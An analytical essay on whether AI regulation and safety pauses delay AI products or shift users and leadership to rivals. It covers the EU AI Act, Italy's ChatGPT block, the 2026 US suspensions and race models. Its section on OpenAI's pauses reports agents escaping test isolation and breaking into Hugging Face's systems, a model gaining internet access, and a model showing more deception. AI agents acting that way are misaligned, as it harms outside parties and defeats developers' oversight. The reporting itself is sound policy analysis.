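| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, lifts and vehicles | The product goes through its existing safety approval, often with an outside reviewer | 2 August 2028 |

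The Act calls the check on a high-risk system a "conformity assessment". A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for instance, will have to test it, document the results and declare that it meets the requirements. This could delay a launch, but nobody outside the company has to approve it. The Act is closest to drug approval for some biometric systems and for products that already needed independent certification, such as many medical devices, because outside reviewers have a larger role there.

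In Europe, developers don't need a regulator's permission to release a frontier model, but they must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can investigate and restrict a model after release, which could still make a cautious developer wait.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, postponed the first group by 16 months and the second by 12. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, the technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines were still unfinished. Missing standards can block a launch just as slow reviews can, and without the postponement, companies would have had to show that they met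 requirements before the guidance on how to do so was finished.

The law loosened some rules, but it also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026 (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*), and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). The deadline for governments to set up "sandboxes", in which companies can test products under a regulator's supervision, slipped to August 2027, according to the law firm VdA. Companies that want this help before the high-risk rules begin may therefore have only four months to get it.

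The European Union passed the amendment quickly for a system in which so many parties can block a law. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so the process took about eight months. One likely reason for the speed is that few governments or companies were ready to meet the existing deadline, which left many alternatives they all preferred to keeping it.

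### Has the Act driven investment away?

The high-risk duties haven't applied to anyone yet, so they can't have held up a product that was otherwise ready to launch. They may have deterred investors who expected compliance to be expensive, and the postponement may since have reassured some of them.

The AI Act's effects on investment in Europe are hard to separate from those of everything else that influences it. The Act covers every member state, so researchers can't compare a regulated EU country with an unregulated one. They can compare Europe with the United States, but the two also differ in energy prices, supply of venture capital and number of large technology companies. A fall in Europe's share of AI investment since 2024 wouldn't by itself be evidence against the Act. A more convincing study might compare European start-ups that sell high-risk systems with similar ones that don't,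 before and after the Act passed and again after the postponement.

Because the Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, some companies might follow its rules worldwide (the Brussels effect), and others might not launch products in Europe. The Act could therefore keep products out of Europe more than it drives companies away.

### Late launches

Several well-known AI products reached Europe late. Google opened its Bard chatbot to the public in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but didn't launch it in the EU until 13 July. Ireland's data protection regulator had said in June that Google hadn't given it enough information about privacy. Anthropic's Claude chatbot arrived in May 2024, about ten months after its American launch. The reasons for that delay are less clear. Both chatbots launched in Europe before the AI Act entered into force, so it did not yet bind either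 company.

Privacy law also helped delay Meta's AI assistant in Europe. Meta paused its European plans in June 2024, after the Irish regulator asked it to delay training on Facebook and Instagram posts, and began a limited European launch in March 2025. Apple blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, when it said in June 2024 that it would withhold Apple Intelligence from the EU. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones.

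Companies' explanations for these delays deserve some scepticism, because a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it. Apple's European launch also coincided with support for French, German and several other languages, so it might have come later than the American one anyway. All four products eventually arrived, and where a law was involved in the delay, it was not the AI Act, so these cases don't show that AI safety review delays launches.

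The wait for Apple Intelligence also varied, from months in Europe to nearly two years in China. In Europe, Apple was deciding how to comply with a competition law, while in China it needed an approval that was much easier to get with a Chinese partner.

### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority went further and suspended a product already in use. It announced the block on ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train its models. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after addressing the authority's concerns. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could use the suspension as a natural experiment.

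Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Users who listed an employer or other organisation normally had a 2.4 per cent chance of publishing a software release on a given day. For those in Italy, that chance fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Broader measures of the same programmers' work didn't change significantly.

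A year later, the economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant overall fall in output. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

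Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed programmers for longer, from eight weeks before the suspension to four weeks after it, and compared Italy with France and Portugal. They found that output was 6.4 per cent lower during the suspension and returned to normal afterwards. Novices' output fell most, by 15 per cent, which directly conflicts with the 2024 result.

The longer period doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Bonabi and colleagues found a drop of about 8 per cent in the first week alone. The studies also measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky mostly recorded whether a programmer did any work on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each one did in a week. The loss was probably modest on average, and the effect on beginners is uncertain.

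Italians quickly looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, the share of Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points. Use of a hard-to-block version of Tor, an anonymous browsing tool, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that output was close to normal in the second and third weeks, which is consistent with people finding other ways to get access, but that it dipped again in the fourth. Few people can have switched to a rival chatbot, since Bard and Claude had not yet launched in Europe.

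ChatGPT was four months old when Italy suspended it, and programmers mostly used it for advice and short pieces of code. By late 2026 many were handing whole tasks to AI agents, so a four-week suspension would probably disrupt their work much more and give them a stronger reason to get around it.

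## Did the US interventions of 2026 slow AI or send users elsewhere?

In June 2026 the US government interrupted access to AI much more widely than Italy had. A Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for customers everywhere. Two weeks later, officials persuaded OpenAI to hold back the public launch of its next model. These interventions are the closest the United States has come to stopping a frontier model at a checkpoint, although neither used the review process President Trump had ordered at the start of the month.

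### A review that developers can decline

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

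News reports generally describe the 30 days as a period before public release (e.g. O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). Under the order, they come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners". If a developer gave those partners a model two weeks before launching it, the government could receive it 44 days before the public did. That need not delay the launch by 44 days, because the developer can finish its own tests in the meantime.

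Sources differ on whether an earlier version of the order would have made review compulsory. In early May, Citizen Digital's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) reported that the administration was considering "requiring" oversight. The economic adviser Kevin Hassett then talked of releasing models after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). But the draft that Trump declined to sign on 21 May was already voluntary. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces that draft in full. The draft and the final order contain the same sentence stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The most important change was the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Officials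 seem to have discussed compulsory review and then dropped it, as Roll Call (2026) reported.

According to Gizmodo, David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, argued that even the draft's voluntary federal review could slow innovation, give China an edge and eventually become mandatory. Trump called off the signing, saying parts of the draft could get in the way of America's lead. He signed the 30-day version less than two weeks later.

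Agencies finished the framework by its early August deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House decided to show it only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), so outsiders can't easily tell how many models have been reviewed or how long each review took.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

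Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also gave a small group of trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. The directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees too, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models stayed available.

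The government was concerned that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including some of its own, could do everything described in the report that had prompted the directive. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

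The intervention therefore produced a stricter safeguard. If Anthropic is right about the older models, the safety gain was small, and the new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. It reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

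The order issued ten days before the directive left the Commerce Department free to use export law, although it seemed to rule out compulsory permission. It states only that its section on model reviews doesn't authorise licensing, and another section preserves the powers that agencies already had. Tsebelis's point that a veto blocks only the route it covers also applies to a promise not to create a veto.

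The directive was effectively a recall, and Anthropic could comply within hours because customers used the model on servers that the company or its cloud partners controlled.

### A two-week wait for GPT-5.6

Officials handled OpenAI more gently. Two White House offices asked it to offer GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. The preview began on 26 June, and the government approved each customer's access (The Next Web, 2026). CAISI ran further tests, OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the public launch followed on 9 July (Axios' *Scoop*).

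| Model | What stopped | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | All customer access | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | All customer access | From 12 June; some US organisations could return from 26 June | 14 days for those organisations, longer for others |
| GPT-5.6 | Public launch | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days |

Whether the GPT-5.6 episode was a checkpoint is debatable. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. That is formally correct, but OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost access to its best models, so it had good reason to think that refusing could harm it. Axios's source also said that OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before the directive to Anthropic, which suggests that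 fear wasn't its only motive. OpenAI agreed to the preview but said it didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default".

### Customers waited while development continued

Both interventions delayed customers' access to finished models, but neither required a developer to stop training. OpenAI paused some training later in the year on its own initiative. The request to OpenAI concerned people outside the company, while the directive to Anthropic also covered internal use by foreign employees. A company with many foreign researchers could lose a lot of work under such a directive, but Anthropic did not estimate in either of its statements how much research was disrupted.

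Anthropic's later releases show no obvious delay. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) lists the release dates of new versions of Opus, the model line customers could still use during the suspension.

| New version of Opus | Release date in 2026 | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 |
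| Opus 5 | 24 July | 57 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 60 |

The suspension fell within the 57-day gap, which is almost exactly the average of the other three. Four gaps are too few to rule out a delay of a week or so, and engineers had probably done much of the work on Opus 5 before June. But if the suspension had halted development for 19 days, the gap would probably have been longer. Within six weeks of the directive, Anthropic had released Opus 5, which nearly matched Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, scoring 79.2 per cent compared with 80.0 per cent.

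This resembles the earlier example of a review that overlaps with work on the next model. The effect could differ if such interruptions became routine. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew models over findings this narrow, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. A company that expected to lose a model three days after launch would also find it harder to raise money for the next one.

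Some investors had that worry. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky, who called the restrictions "hugely bearish", meaning very bad for share values. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear rules but said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target". These reactions came in the first weeks and don't establish that anyone cancelled an investment. But they fit the experience with data centres, where developers can plan more easily for a known condition than for a pause of unknown length.

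### When British testers had to wait

In the autumn, the US government delayed a safety check instead of a product. Leading developers voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models before release, and it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Officials wanted time to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

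On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The report came 17 days after the news of the request, although the British were already waiting for Mythos 5.1 when that news broke.

The White House's request would have put the American and British reviews in sequence instead of in parallel. A developer would then have to launch later or give the British less time to test. Since the British tests are voluntary and the developer wants to launch, it would probably cut testing time more than it delayed the launch. A rule about the order of reviews can therefore weaken safety review even if every reviewer can still take part.

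### Where Fable 5's users went

The 19-day suspension is useful to researchers because the government chose the dates and every customer lost the model at once. Hua used it to find out whether programmers get more done with a model that scores higher on tests.

The study uses public records from GitHub, where programmers submit changes to a project's code as "pull requests". Claude's programming tool can add a line to a pull request crediting the model used. Hua identified 297 developers who had credited Fable 5 during its first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers who had credited Opus 4.8, the strongest Anthropic model still available, and had not been found using Fable 5. Hua then compared how each group's share of pull requests accepted within seven days changed when Fable 5 became unavailable and when it returned.

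Access to Fable 5 raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could easily have been zero. Its users didn't slow down during the suspension either. They opened an average of 4.8 requests a day before the model's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after the model returned.

Hua acknowledges that acceptance is a crude measure. Developers accepted over 90 per cent of requests anyway, and in a sample Hua checked, 95 per cent of the acceptances came from the person who had written the code. A better model could have saved them time or given them better code without changing the acceptance rate much. One of Hua's alternative calculations, which weighted developers equally and included all their requests, showed a significant gain of 3.6 points. Still, the study is fairly good evidence that losing Fable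 5 for 19 days did not cause a large drop in completed work among these programmers.

The Fable 5 suspension doesn't establish how disruptive a complete loss of AI would be in 2026. Unlike Italian programmers, who lost ChatGPT entirely in 2023, Fable 5's users had used their new tool for only three days and could go back to the previous one. Most of them did. During the suspension, 74.6 per cent of their requests that credited Claude named Opus 4.8. After Fable 5 returned, 26.9 per cent named Fable 5, down from 82.3 per cent in its first three days. Temporary usage limits and the release of another Anthropic model on 30 June may partly explain the weak recovery.

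This looks like displacement to an older model from the same company, but the data can't show how many developers switched to competitors. The 74.6 per cent covers only requests that credit Claude, so a developer who switched to an OpenAI or Chinese model would drop out of the count.

Hua's figures also allow a rough check on whether developers left Claude. These developers credited Claude in 16.5 per cent of their requests in the three days after Fable 5's release and in 6.7 per cent during the suspension, the same share as before the release. If the suspension had driven many developers away from Claude, the share should have fallen below its pre-release level. The check could still miss a modest shift, since only 84 of the 253 developers who opened requests during the suspension credited Claude at all.

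Falling back on Opus 4.8 probably reduced risk in general, because Opus 4.8 is less capable. But the switch may have done little about the government's specific concern, since Anthropic lists Opus 4.8 among the models that could do what the report described. In the earlier formula for displacement, k (the relative risk of the substitute) would be close to 1 for that task and lower for harder tasks.

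### Chinese models were gaining before June

Sacks warned after the two interventions that the United States would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Around the same time, Axios reported a surge in the use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one account. If customers were leaving American models because the government might switch them off, OpenRouter's usage data would be an obvious place to look for evidence of it.

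The trend began too early for that to be the main explanation. Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter in February 2026, about four months before the directive. Their use had reached 5.16 trillion tokens, compared with 2.7 trillion for American models, in figures reported that month by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and OpenRouter uses tokens to measure how much text each model handles.)

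The Chinese lead kept growing, and a later count by Sinolytics, a consultancy that studies China, put it at more than four to one. The June measures may have contributed, but price is a more convincing explanation. A million tokens of output cost $0.28 from DeepSeek V4 Flash and $25 from Claude Opus 4.8, about 89 times as much. Axios also linked the surge to customers' efforts to cut costs. Sinolytics adds that free offers from the Chinese company Tencent and the American company Nvidia helped to raise weekly volume on the platform by about 150 per cent. Since prices and free offers also affected usage, the totals don't show how many customers left because of the suspension.

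OpenRouter's data is also unrepresentative. It excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and companies that buy access from the developer, and OpenRouter probably attracts customers who compare prices. Token counts are a poor measure of the value of the work. Anthropic had only about 12 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026), so its customers paid about seven times as much per token as everyone else. Cheap models can therefore account for most tokens while expensive ones keep much of the demanding work. Customers who lost Fable 5 would probably be easier to find in the spending figures, but monthly shares of spending wouldn't show why customers switched.

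Even a small shift caused by the June measures could last. A customer who switches during a three-week interruption may build a product around the substitute and stay with it long after the original model returns.

Some substitutes also have weaker safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model announced in July. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading closed models in cyberattack tests, but its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A customer who moved from Fable 5 to a model like this would get a less capable system with fewer effective restrictions, so risk could rise or fall.

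### Allies look for alternatives

The directive may have a slower effect on countries that depend on American models. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning. They want governments to negotiate guarantees of access, run more AI on computers they control and keep open-weight models as a fallback. They also suggest countries in a region could pool their resources.

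They are much less optimistic about national frontier models. The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. If the British government had decided in June 2026 to replace Fable 5 with its own equivalent, it could not have done so quickly and might never have caught up.

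Britain's interest in independence also predated the directive. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya published two days after Anthropic withdrew its models, mentions that the government had already announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. The suspension gave supporters of such spending a concrete example, but it will take years to find out whether it changed how much governments spend. If it did, the pattern would resemble that of carbon markets, which affected new investment more than existing production.

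A country that wants protection from another American suspension will find it easier to download a model than to train one. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so a control meant to keep foreigners from using advanced AI could give American allies a reason to rely on China.

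## If one lab or country waits, does another take the lead?

Most developers who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 went back to an older model until it returned. But if a company stops work on a new model, a rival that keeps going may finish first. If the rival is less careful, waiting could make the public less safe. The Trump administration makes this argument about China. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) includes the remark, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

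The risk that a rival takes the lead is a good reason not to wait only if the rival keeps going, the delay is long enough for it to catch up, and it matters who is first.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument mathematically. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

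Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams can see each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by d. If the leader chooses safety s, its chance of avoiding disaster, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Winning is then worth about s − d to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between them. The two are equal when s = d/e, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving its rival a reason to overtake. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) chooses safety of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With half the enmity, the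 same lead allows safety of 0.6, which reduces the chance of disaster to 40 per cent.

The table applies the paper's formulas with μ set to 1, which means the largest possible difference in capability counts as much as dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
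| Each team knows only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Teams know everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity raise the danger, while it falls when skill matters more than risk-taking. For two bitter rivals that know each other's capabilities, raising μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, from 1 to 4 lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 23 per cent.

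Development is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. This is a problem for disclosure rules, since published test results help developers work out how close their rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

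The model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. If a checkpoint holds every team to the same level of safety, the most capable team still wins, so no team loses its place by complying. A checkpoint that binds only the leader can change the winner. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of one bitter rival in capability, and a law makes the leader choose a safety level of 0.9. The rival can now win with any safety level below 0.6, and it has no reason to go much lower. The leader loses, but the chance of disaster still falls from 70 per cent to about 40 per cent, because the rival no longer has to give up as much safety to win.

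That result depends on the rival fearing a disaster as much as the leader does. A rival that thought the danger was imaginary might take no precautions, which in the model would make a disaster certain.

Another important assumption is that the race has a finish line and only the winner matters. Real developers release one AI model after another, and the company in second place still has customers. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. The assumption becomes more realistic if AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead could then grow into a large one. The race model also assumes that teams can't make binding agreements and that every precaution slows them down, although customers may prefer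 a safer product.

### How quickly does waiting use up a lead?

A developer that is six months ahead and loses one month is still five months ahead. If it loses a month in every development cycle, for example because each review halts work on the next model, its rival catches up after six cycles.

Rivals may also slow down when the leader does, because they learn from the leader. They can copy its published methods, train on its models' answers, or see that something is possible. The last column of this table assumes that each delay to the leader delays the rival by half as long.

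| Cycles completed | Lead after losing one month once | Lead after losing a month every cycle | The same, if half of each delay also slows the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 12 | 5 | 6 months behind | 0 |

Nobody has measured how much of a leader's delay passes on to its rivals, and the assumption that half does is only an illustration. A rival that relied entirely on imitating the leader would never catch up, while one that did all its own research wouldn't slow down at all.

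America's lead over China is probably several months. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The best Chinese models were still some months behind late that year. With a seven-month lead, the United States could delay by a month several times and stay ahead, but it could not add a month to every cycle for long.

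The gap in computing power looks much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. If both sites used their chips equally well, a training run that took one month at Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger. This compares only two sites rather than the countries' total capacity, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite having fewer chips. But the shortage makes it harder for them to pull ahead during an American pause.

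American companies are much closer to each other. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, and the two models had come out about a week apart. Test scores don't translate neatly into months, but a delay of a few weeks could plausibly change which American company has the best model, even if it makes little difference between countries.

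### Are short leads a reason to regulate?

The legal scholar Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that it is foolish to give up safety permanently for a lead that disappears within months. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. Abiri calls the belief that countries must give up oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and disputes three assumptions behind it: that a lead lasts, that rules slow innovation significantly, and that racing makes a country more secure.

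People who worry about China can draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, because even a modest delay might be enough to lose a short lead. Which conclusion is right depends on whether being a few months ahead would be decisive. If it wouldn't be, neither country gains much by skipping safety tests. A few months could be decisive if AI had begun to improve itself quickly. Losing the lead would then be harmful, but so would winning with a model that nobody had tested properly.

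The second part of Abiri's argument, that good rules often speed up innovation and that investment flows towards regulated markets, is less convincing. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules, and one review Abiri cites found that those rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But companies introduced far fewer new drugs after the United States tightened drug approval in 1962, and carbon markets pushed some investment elsewhere. A badly designed checkpoint could slow developers a good deal. The third part holds up better, because a dangerous model can harm the country that built it, whoever is ahead.

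### What happened when OpenAI stopped

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a breach by the company's AI agents in 2026 forced it to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other during a test found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026).

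On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

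OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead, so customers waited two to six weeks longer for a new flagship. The pauses did not push OpenAI out of the top two. Without them, it might have spent a few more weeks in first place, since GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out before Fable 5.2, but nobody outside the company can compare the shelved model with its rivals. OpenAI's experience is evidence that a leading company can stop for a week or two and remain competitive, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a six-month pause.

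The disadvantage of slowing down may not have fallen on OpenAI alone either, because Anthropic later slowed down too. At the end of November, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors didn't obviously see this caution as very bad for the company.

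The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticized the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. A wait that short would slow Anthropic very little. Even if Anthropic lost all 14 days each time, it would take 13 frontier models to use up a six-month lead, and it should lose less than that because its staff can keep working with older models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A company that waited that long alone could lose a six-month lead within two or three models, which helps explain why Anthropic is asking for a law before it waits that long itself.

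### Anthropic's changing promise to pause

Anthropic has become less willing, in its written policy, to pause if its rivals don't. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, would have required the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. It allowed a looser approach only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

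The October 2024 version widened this exception. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, reasoning that its own models would then add little to the total risk. The third version, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic warned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still expected to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

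This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, where a leader can give up some of its lead to be safer, but a follower has little room to slow down. It also creates a loophole, because a company can always find a reason to think it isn't clearly ahead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

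He describes another way a careful leader can affect its rivals. Anthropic asks people who choose it over a competitor because of a safety practice to tell the competitor why, and he reports that other companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that a careful company in front also speeds up the whole field. By the same reasoning, a leader that waits should slow the field somewhat.

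### Slowing down together

If a developer that waits alone risks falling behind, developers could all wait at once. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a way to do this. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, which would pause related work too. They would resume once they had put suitable precautions in place. Developers would have less to lose by admitting a failure, because rivals couldn't use the pause to overtake them.

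Support for coordination grew quickly after the Hugging Face breach. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, and did not ask for an immediate pause (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, saying he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until developers had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

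In September Amodei published a three-step plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check its training as well as its finished models. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay on the same day, and Altman also committed OpenAI to using outside evaluators.

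Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety research. He argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. The value of waiting therefore depends on what people can learn in the meantime, a factor the race model leaves out.

Other people distrust a slowdown that the leading companies design. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was ahead when he called for everyone to slow down. A shared limit on the pace of development would tend to preserve that lead. Competition law is another obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. The companies have asked for an exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call a ruse.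 A limit set by a public body would avoid some of this problem, though it would still favour whoever was ahead when it began.

The details of an agreement are also unsettled. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that when people talk about pacing AI, "no one knows what that means". An agreement needs a measure of progress, a limit, a penalty and somebody with the authority to order a stop. Perez found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven of 40 legal and policy documents on AI from the United States, Europe and Asia.

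### Could anyone tell who was cheating?

Developers will wait only if they believe that others are waiting too. Monitoring computing power could help them check. Cloud companies can sometimes detect a large training run, inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, and a new data centre as large as xAI's Colossus 2 would be hard to hide.

It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing, because the same data centre can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of agents on research. A ban on training runs above a certain size might be fairly easy to check with meters, chip records and occasional inspections. Anthropic's 14-day rule would be harder to check, because breaking it means giving a finished model work the rule forbids, which might look the same from outside as serving customers. Checking a rule like this takes people inside the company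 who can read its records, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verification. Better training methods would also weaken any limit based on computing power.

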